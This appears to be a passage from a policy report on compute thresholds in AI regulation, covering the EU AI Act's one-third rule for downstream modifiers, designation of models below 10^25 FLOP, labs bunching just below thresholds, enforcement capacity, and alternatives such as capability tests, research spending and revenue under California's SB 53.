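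But someone who needs only a few answers, such as a criminal group looking for a software vulnerability or a company working on one valuable problem, could afford to spend 1,000 times more on each attempt. The model's training compute would be a poor guide to what it could do for them. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, warns that a rapid increase in the compute used to run models could undermine rules based on training compute.

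The report finds the effects less clear when labs use the extra compute during training. A lab can have a model reason at length, train it to reach the same answers more directly, and then repeat the process with the improved model, which could lead to a form of self-improvement. The European count handles this case fairly well, because the long answers are private synthetic data and the compute used to generate them is included. But if the lab trains each version from scratch instead of continuing to train the last one, the earlier versions serve only as teachers for the next, and the compute used to train them probably drops out of the count.

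## When does changing someone else's model make you its provider?

Most companies that build on AI adapt a model that another developer has trained, for example to draft contracts or answer a bank's customers. Treating all of them as providers under the EU AI Act would require tens of thousands of small firms and hobbyists to document their work, but treating none of them as providers would let a developer avoid the Act's duties by starting from someone else's parameters. A recital mentions that developers can fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change that takes, so the European Commission set a test in its 2025 guidelines.

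### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the changed model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimated, a modifier would have to spend about $13 million to reach it.

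The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a bigger model. The usual formula counts six operations per parameter per token for both the original training and the modification. The parameters cancel out, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. That is about 5.2 trillion tokens for the 405-billion-parameter Llama and about 5 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter version.

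That rule treats large and small models alike, as the Commission intended, but not models trained on different amounts of text. If two models are the same size but one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 18 trillion, a modifier can use nine times as much compute on the second before becoming its provider.

The European Commission also reasons that such a large modification probably uses enough new data to matter for copyright, and that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how the modification will affect the risks. It conceded that few modifications might meet the criterion in 2025 and called the criterion primarily forward-looking. In its FAQ, the Commission wrote that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

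It isn't always clear who the modifier is. Some labs let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the parameters. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment, and control over the parameters may be an important factor. A bank that uploads its documents to a lab's fine-tuning service might therefore not be the modifier.

### What if the modifier doesn't know the original figure?

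If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses the compute threshold for the model's tier instead. The cutoff for becoming the provider is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

If the original model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier that doesn't know the figure faces a lower threshold than one that does. For the largest Llama, this fallback threshold is about a quarter of the one for an informed firm. The difference is bigger in the lower tier. The 70-billion-parameter Llama took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so an informed modifier's threshold is 2.1 × 10^24, more than 60 times the fallback. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out how much compute the original model took. The exception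 is a model that the Commission has placed in the upper tier although it took less than 10^25 FLOP. If it took 5 × 10^24, the fallback is twice the true threshold.

A firm has more room to stay below the threshold by skewing its estimates than by not knowing the original model's compute. The Commission allows a 30% error margin on both the original model's compute and the modification's. If a firm overestimated the first by 30% and underestimated the second by 30%, a modification that used 60% of the original compute would be reported as 32%. Doing this on purpose would break the guidelines, which require the firm's best judgement.

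The compute that counts also differs by tier. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. A firm that modifies such a model can apparently leave out the compute it used to generate private training data, but it would have to include that compute if the model had systemic risk.

### What changes above the line

A firm that becomes the provider of an ordinary model by modifying it has duties only for its modification. It must document the change, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of those data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The jump in cost is small, and few firms would redesign a product to avoid it.

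A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original compute takes on the upper tier's full duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model belongs in that tier too. Staying below the threshold can therefore make sense. A firm that had planned to use 35% of the original compute could get under a third by dropping about 5% of its data, with hardly any effect on the product.

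Modifying an older model doesn't seem to postpone these duties. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the grace period for models already on the market in August 2025 doesn't cover anyone else who significantly modifies one.

### How the line moved after the consultation

The European Commission's first proposal, its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, was much stricter. It set fixed lines at a third of the threshold for each tier. The threshold for general-purpose models was then 10^22 FLOP, so a modifier would have taken on the ordinary duties at about 3.3 × 10^21. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens would reach that line. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) treats the one-third threshold as unchanged between draft and final text, but the final line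 for that Llama model is more than 600 times higher than the draft's.

| Original model's compute | Draft: ordinary duties | Draft: upper-tier duties | Final: becoming a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 7.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

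The draft had a second test for the upper tier, which produces the first two figures in the draft's column. If the original model was below 10^25 FLOP, the modifier had to add its own compute to the original's, and took on the upper-tier duties if the sum exceeded 10^25. The Commission reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model for systemic risk.

The final section on modifiers doesn't repeat this test, which seems to leave a gap. Suppose a firm takes Qwen2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it with another 2.5 × 10^24. The guidelines count the compute behind inherited parameters, so the new model's total is 1.04 × 10^25 and it should be in the upper tier. But the firm added less than a third of the original compute, so the indicator doesn't make it a provider, and the original developer's model stayed below 10^25. This can happen whenever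 the original model is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes several popular models with about 70 billion parameters. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, or designate the model.

The one-third rule probably hasn't changed since the European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 threshold, and the second date is exactly a year after the real one. At the end of April 2026, the Commission's publication page still gave the 2025 date and listed no revision. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has since published another FAQ. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the FAQ explains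 that duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control.

### Three firms at 30% each

Suppose three firms modify the largest Llama model in turn, each adding 30% of the original training compute, or 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. Together they add 90%, bringing the total to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It isn't clear that any of the three is a provider.

The answer depends on what "original model" means for the second and third firms, which the Commission didn't define:

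- If it always means Meta's model, each firm is at 30%.
- If it means the version each firm received, the second firm is at 23% and the third at 19%, because the model they start from has had more training.
- If the third firm has to count everything done since Meta's release, it is at 90% and becomes the provider.

The first reading fits the guidelines best. They contrast the modifier with the "original provider", which can only be Meta if nobody downstream has become a provider. Resetting makes more sense once someone has, because there is then a new provider with its own documentation. Resetting would also be the most lenient rule for a chain of modifiers. If three firms each used their full third, the model would end up with 2.4 times its original compute, compared with twice under a fixed original.

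The third reading would close the gap, but it fits the wording poorly, since the Commission refers to the compute that one modifier uses for "the modification". It would also make the last firm responsible for training it didn't do and may know little about. A regulator with a strong case would do better to argue that the last firm's own work changed the model significantly, whatever its share of the compute.

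Splitting modifications across a chain of firms doesn't avoid provider status if the firms are really one developer. Anyone who has a model developed by others and markets it under their own name is its provider, so a company couldn't escape that status by commissioning three contractors. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether several rounds of modification by a single firm are added together. It advises firms to keep a running total, because the Commission counts compute cumulatively elsewhere.

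The chain is far-fetched as a deliberate scheme because it needs three firms that will each spend about $11 million and pass the improved parameters on. It is more likely to happen without planning, as developers improve one another's open models over several years until the result has little in common with the model that the first provider documented.

### Small changes that matter

The main objection to the one-third rule is that a modification can use little compute and still make a model much more capable or more dangerous. The training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 used no more than 19% of V3's training compute, so another firm doing the same training would have stayed well below the threshold.

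Removing safeguards takes far less compute. Training the largest Llama model on 10 million tokens of answers to dangerous questions would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of the threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites experiments that cheaply removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model, and others in which fine-tuning weakened safeguards without the user intending it.

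The one-third threshold is only indicative. A firm that deliberately removed a model's refusals could have changed its systemic risk significantly, and the Commission could then treat the firm as a provider at any level of compute. This discretion may make little difference in practice, because the Commission's FAQ describes the exceptional circumstances as those "specifically" where the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That makes the indicator close to the test itself. In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office also assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk.

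The other reply is that the original provider keeps its duties. A provider of a systemic-risk model has to assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, and it is foreseeable that someone will try to remove the safeguards. This works reasonably well when the provider runs the model on its own servers and can cut a customer off. It works less well once anyone can download the parameters, because the provider can't take them back. If the original model is below 10^25 FLOP, its provider has no systemic-risk duties.

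Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who updates the documentation after a small modification. By implication, the original provider does, although modifiers have no legal duty to tell it what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports, audit rights and compensation. A provider of an open-source model has less freedom to do this, because it can lose the Act's open-source exemptions if its licence restricts modification.

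Williams and colleagues don't want to regulate every modifier either. Modifiers are numerous and varied, and they often lack the information about the underlying model needed to assess its risks. Williams and colleagues would first require the original developers to limit the risks from modification, then add narrow duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the change adds or amplifies risks. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that they count reinforcement learning from human feedback and removing safeguards as substantial modifications, and new instructions and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Their approach would catch the modification that fell below the compute threshold by a factor of half a million. But while a firm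 can calculate its compute before it starts training, it may not know how the training changed the model's risks until it has tested the result.

### Legal advice and other laws

Law firms' published advice on the one-third rule is mostly about keeping records. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company whose modest fine-tuning is well below the threshold remains only the provider of its own product, and recommends recording why its modifications don't meet the criteria. Neither CMS nor Orrick recommends holding fine-tuning below a third to avoid the duties. But an honest firm and one that had deliberately trimmed its training would keep much the same records, so the Commission couldn't use them to tell the two apart.

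Staying below a third also doesn't settle a modifier's other responsibilities:

| Law | What makes a modifier responsible | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ordinary model | A significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original compute | Documenting its own change |
| AI Act, systemic-risk model | The same | All upper-tier duties |
| AI Act, high-risk system | A substantial modification of the system, whatever its compute | The duties of the system's provider |
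| EU Product Liability Directive | A substantial modification, as Hacker and Holweg read it | Damage caused by defects |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million | The duties of a developer |
| California, SB 53 | A total above 10^26 FLOP, including later modifications | The duties of a frontier developer |

The rules on high-risk systems can apply to a firm that has done no training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of using an existing system in a new, high-risk area. A firm can also become a model's provider without modifying it. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's market and someone else builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission regards the product's seller as the model's provider.

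Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and product liability law to match, so that whoever becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer. Under their risk-based test, a firm that trained a chatbot to give dangerous advice could be liable for the harm even if it used very little compute. The possibility of such a claim may matter more to a cautious company than the Commission's paperwork.

SB 1047's fixed fine-tuning threshold would have been close to Europe's for a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, since Europe's threshold is a third of the original compute, or about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model the size of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, SB 1047's threshold would have been only 6% of the original compute. A firm that fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold would have produced a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to guard against the harm that derivative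 could do.

SB 53 sets no separate compute threshold for developers who modify existing models. The compute it counts includes changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether the original model's compute counts when another company trained it. Suppose a firm uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25. The total is above the threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the firm could argue that it had used only 2 × 10^25.

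## How do AI laws deal with models that stay just below the line?

A developer that keeps a model under 10^25 FLOP may still have to meet the EU's upper-tier duties. The AI Act reserves that tier for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the tier, and a provider above it can argue that its model doesn't belong there. The Commission's power makes staying below the threshold a less reliable way to avoid the duties, while the chance to contest the presumption could give developers less reason to stay below it.

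### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts. *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), part of the rules for the panel, gives the AI Office two weeks to process a complete alert. To designate a model, the Commission must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

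The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds the number of business customers and end users. Several of these would count against a lab that made up for a smaller training run in other ways. For example, a model distilled from a frontier model might have a modest compute total but excellent data and millions of users.

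The developer's motive isn't one of the criteria, so the Commission can't designate a model just because a lab trimmed it to 9.9 × 10^24. The model has to be comparable to the best, which is now a demanding test. The largest known training run in September 2026 used about 50 times the threshold, and an ordinary model trained just below 10^25 is far behind the best. So designation is mainly a risk for models that get unusually good results from their compute. DeepSeek's R1 was one such model. In January 2025 it came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model with roughly half the threshold's compute or less, but the Act's duties didn't begin until that August.

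A designated provider has to comply only from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision. At worst, a lab that lawfully stayed below the threshold has to meet the same obligations later, perhaps with more disruption because the model is already on sale. It can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new and objective reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

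The Commission's power to designate models below the cutoff changes little in the earlier worked example. With a value of scale of $50 million and a compliance cost of $2 million, a lab would stop at the cutoff if it otherwise wanted up to 1.22 times as much compute. If the lab sees a 50% chance that the Commission will designate the model soon after release, its expected saving falls to $1 million, but it would still stop if it wanted up to 1.15 times the cutoff. In this model, bunching shrinks with the square root of the saving, so halving the saving reduces bunching by only about 29%.

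An ordinary undertrained model probably has far less than a 50% chance of being designated. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation of a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, so a designation should eventually become public.

### Notice before training

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting as soon as it learns that its model will meet the threshold. Labs reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they usually know this before the main run starts. A lab therefore can't put off deciding whether to report a model until it sees how good the model is. But if it cuts a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^24 before starting, it has nothing to report and has broken no rule.

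Hiding that a model has crossed the threshold is much riskier. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties apply from the day the model met the threshold, so the provider may have been in breach of all of them for months. A small provider that saves €1 million by keeping quiet would lose on average if its chance of paying the maximum fine of €15 million were more than about one in 15. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which faces a maximum fine of €600 million, the same saving would be outweighed by a chance of more than one in 600. However, actual fines may be well below the maximum, and a provider near the threshold could plausibly cite the 30% error margin in the guidelines as an excuse.

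The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, access a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, notes in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers.

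These powers could fill a gap in the Commission's data, since only providers above the threshold have to notify it. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must still give the AI Office their technical documentation on request. The Commission could ask for the calculation behind any compute figure between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, where a 30% error could hide the fact that a model had crossed the threshold. Few models are probably in this range, since Epoch AI's table up to March 2025 has at most 12 separate models in the wider range from 5 × 10^24 to 10^25. These checks could expose misreporting, but a lab that actually trained a smaller model would pass them.

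### Arguing for release

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider. The European Commission expects the provider to include the model's test scores, or forecast scores if training isn't finished, and strongly advises it to describe the model's design, data and training methods. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exemption, because the Commission considers that a model still poses systemic risks even if they have been mitigated.

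If the Commission accepts the arguments, the upper-tier duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

This could make the notch smaller for the labs most likely to bunch. The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better case than one at 5 × 10^25. It also treats "most advanced" as a standard that rises over time. A lab planning a model slightly above 10^25 in late 2026 could plausibly show that the model will be well behind the frontier, and then the lab wouldn't need to reduce the model's compute to stay below the threshold.

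But submitting arguments doesn't suspend the duties, and the guidelines set no deadline for a decision. A lab that has to evaluate its model while it waits will already have spent much of the money it hoped to save. Cutting the training run by 10% is quicker and more certain. Release from the duties would do more to discourage bunching if the Commission usually decided before training ended, which the early notice makes possible.

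### Who does the checking

The unit with these powers had 36 staff shortly before they took effect, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss safety practices with a provider, and to use its formal powers only when these aren't enough. Much of its visible work in 2026 has concerned the largest labs. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, and it has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. These are sensible priorities, but they leave less time to check whether a model reported at 9.5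 × 10^24 FLOP used 1.1 × 10^25.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups make a similar complaint. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about compute. Current penalties give a large company good reason not to lie about crossing the threshold, but they barely affect a lab that uses slightly less training compute to stay below it.

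### A threshold from 2023

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is growing quickly, which adds to the work. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this number up to 2028. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between a historical rate of 6.3 and a more cautious estimate of 3.4. They also assumed that 40% of that compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that.

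They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it. They let the largest model's share vary between 5% and 50%, because a year with one giant run leaves less compute for others. After 1,000 simulations, they reported the median and the range that contained 90% of the results:

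| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell within its ranges. They had fitted the model to those same years, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025 is slightly better evidence, because it was already within the range for the end of that year.

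The forecast probably misses some less prominent models, because the database behind it includes only notable ones. The forecast also counts models that never go on sale in Europe. Kumar and Manning add that the rules could discourage companies from releasing models above the thresholds, which would make the forecast too high. Their forecast is therefore a rough estimate of what would happen without the rules, which a bunching study needs. But a range from 103 to 306 is far too wide to show whether a handful of models are missing.

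Pressure to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2025, arguing that 10^25 covered less capable models than legislators had intended.

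The paper, criticising a draft rule for downstream modifiers, also warned that a firm might skip minor safety modifications to keep a model's total compute below the threshold. The original provider could face the same choice, since its fine-tuning counts too. The danger seems small, because minor fine-tuning takes so little compute that the problem would arise only if a model were already very close to the threshold.

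The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which doesn't require the full legislative procedure. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a duty to update the threshold when necessary, though the Commission has a lot of discretion to decide when. In early 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). The threshold might therefore change before the Commission improves its criteria for models below it.

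Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a formal review in May assessed other parts of the Act, namely its lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The threshold was apparently still 10^25 in early December 2026.

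### Where a different threshold would move the bunching

If the threshold stays at 10^25, the largest labs will keep training far above it and have no reason to consider it. The developers near it will increasingly be smaller companies and public institutes, which may gain less from scale and so be more willing to cut a model's training compute to save on compliance. Their models will fall further behind the frontier each year, but better algorithms will make a model just below 10^25 more capable than it would be today.

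Raising the threshold to 10^26 would move the bunching to the new line without reducing the number of models near it. The medians in Kumar and Manning's forecast imply about 15 new models a year between 10^25 and 10^26 through 2028, and about the same number between 10^26 and 10^27 from 2026. Models in the lower range would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

Bunching would probably be weaker at 10^26, because labs that train models of that size tend to care more about scale. With 15 new models a year in the tenfold range above the cutoff and a compliance cost of $2 million, one or two models a year would stay just below the cutoff if the value of scale is $50 million, and about one every three years if it is $1 billion. With a compliance cost of $20 million, about four a year would stay below at the lower value of scale and about one a year at the higher.

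However, raising the European threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would give labs more reason to stay below it. California and New York also use 10^26, so a lab just below that line would avoid both the European and American duties, whereas now it avoids only the American ones. The increase would also be offset in about 17 months if the compute used for frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. A regulator could, for example, cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one at the start of each three-month period. In their median forecast, this rule would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would make it easier for a regulator to plan its staffing. Whether the rule makes sense depends on the risk. If a certain amount of compute is enough to make a model dangerous, that model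 is still dangerous after someone trains a bigger one.

Labs would find it harder to stay just below a moving threshold. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A lab starting a six-month training run wouldn't know what the threshold would be at the end, so it would need a wide margin to be sure of staying below it.

But if the lab's finished model was slightly above the threshold, the lab could instead delay its release until a competitor released a much larger one. A new model at 2 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and free the waiting lab from the extra duties. The regulator would also need a reliable figure for the largest training run, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

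### Announcing a change in advance

Labs would have some warning of a new European threshold, because the Parliament and the member states get at least three months to object to a delegated act. Suppose the Commission announces that the threshold will rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in six months. A lab that wants to train a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could stop just below 10^25, release the model, and finish training after the change. An announced increase could therefore cause more bunching at the old threshold for a while, since labs would give up the extra capability only until the new one took effect.

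A lab could also hold back a finished model until the new threshold applies. If a month's delay costs $10 million, as assumed earlier, saving $2 million justifies waiting about six days, and saving $20 million justifies two months. There might be fewer releases shortly before the change and more just after it, but few labs would wait half a year.

Announcing a lower threshold in advance would encourage labs to release larger models before it took effect, especially if existing models got extra time to comply, as the AI Act allows for models already on the market in August 2025. American merger deals clustered below the threshold in force rather than around the following year's, which suggests that firms respond mostly to the rule that applies at the time.

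Labs have heard talk of raising the threshold since 2025, but without a date, this should have a weaker effect. A lab that expects its duties to lapse soon has somewhat less reason to undertrain a model to avoid them. However, much of the cost of those duties comes from evaluation and documentation around the time of release, and the lab wouldn't recover that money if the threshold rose a year later.

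### California and New York

California's SB 53 gives officials no power to designate a model below 10^26 FLOP. The law does not cover a developer whose largest model used 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable that model is. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows California's law, appears to work the same way. A lab that stays below these thresholds therefore has more certainty than it would in Europe.

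SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department has to favor definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, which would make misreporting harder. But the legislature would have to pass any change.

New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the RAISE Act and report each year. The 10^26 figure is in the statute there too, so changing it would probably take a new law. Developers would then see a proposed threshold long before it applied, but they couldn't be sure the law would pass.

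## Would a different yardstick be harder to game?

A law could also sort developers by something other than compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, considers how early a developer can know a figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Verification matters because an earlier AI law in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance", where a company publishes nothing and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. SB 53's yearly review must weigh much the same points, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

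| Yardstick | What it measures | Who controls the number | How a developer could stay below | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scale of training | The developer | Undertrain, distill, or leave compute out of the count | Little with the developer's records; unreliable without them |
| Capability test | What the model can do | Whoever runs the test | Test less, or later | Months of expert work per model |
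| Research spending | Size of the AI effort | The developer | Book costs elsewhere, or split the company | An audit, and a view on what counts as AI research |
| Revenue | Commercial size | Customers, and partly the accountants | Delay sales, or keep the lab outside a larger group | Little if the accounts are audited |
| Users | Reach | Customers, though the company does the counting | Count narrowly, or sell through resellers | Server logs; nearly impossible for downloadable models |
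| Headcount | Size of the workforce | The employer | Use contractors, or declare fewer staff | Little with payroll records |

### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests track risk more closely than compute does. A small model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities would fall below a compute threshold, but a test of that skill should catch it.

A test score depends on how hard the tester tries. Better prompts, more tools or more attempts can raise it, and reasoning models do better on many tasks when allowed to reason for longer. A rule would have to specify all these conditions. A developer could also benefit from a weak result, so the usual proposal is to have outsiders run or repeat the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that outsiders can reproduce an evaluation, whereas confirming a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's computers.

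Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. The public currently learns much of what it knows about these capabilities from developers' own research, so a law that discouraged that research could leave everyone worse informed. Outside testing solves this problem only if it is compulsory.

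Testing is also expensive. The Future Society assumed that evaluating one model would take five people four months. If every developer had to run such an evaluation to find out whether the law covered its model, the jump in cost at the threshold would shrink, but only because developers below it would be paying too.

Some proposals compare models with one another instead of setting a fixed score. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, suggests covering models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A developer can't very confidently aim just below such a line, because the line depends on what competitors release. But a model can have one dangerous specialty and still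 score poorly on general tests, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges.

A secret threshold would be even harder to game. The federal government's voluntary review uses classified tests of hacking ability, so a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold. But that developer also can't plan for the duties that apply above it, which is a serious drawback if they are compulsory.

### Counting research spending

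Ball argued in 2024 that developers try to economise on compute anyway. With Ramakrishnan, he proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

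A threshold based on a lab's research spending would remove most of the benefit of undertraining a model. A lab that spends $3 billion a year on research could save roughly $11 million by cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP, at the earlier price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, but it would still be far above the spending threshold.

A spending test also counts much of what a compute count can miss, such as failed experiments and training a teacher model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute rule has to answer. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover a small model that uses it? They expect developers to exploit such ambiguities to stay just below a threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that don't improve safety.

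But a company near $1 billion could exploit ambiguities too. Someone has to decide whether an engineer who improves both a model and a product is doing research, and how much a technology group charges its own lab for chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a cruder trick, in which a developer splits its spending among several companies. Courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be obvious because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for shell companies, but less so for costs moved between departments of the same company.

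The more serious objection is that a spending test misses dangerous models from developers that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites DeepSeek as a reason to avoid generic tests of company size, which could also cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI research would avoid covering those firms, but it would still miss dangerous models from developers that spend little.

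### Revenue and affiliates

SB 53 applies its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents, along with the removal of the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

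The revenue figure includes affiliates. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. A technology group therefore can't get below the threshold by moving its lab into a subsidiary with no sales. A large company that finances a lab but doesn't control it isn't an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count toward the lab's total.

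Few labs would turn away customers to keep revenue below $500 million. Suppose the heavier duties cost $2 million a year and a lab keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. It would give up at most $10 million in revenue to avoid them, so only a lab that expected between $500 million and $510 million would turn customers away. A lab that grows from $300 million to $900 million in a year skips that range.

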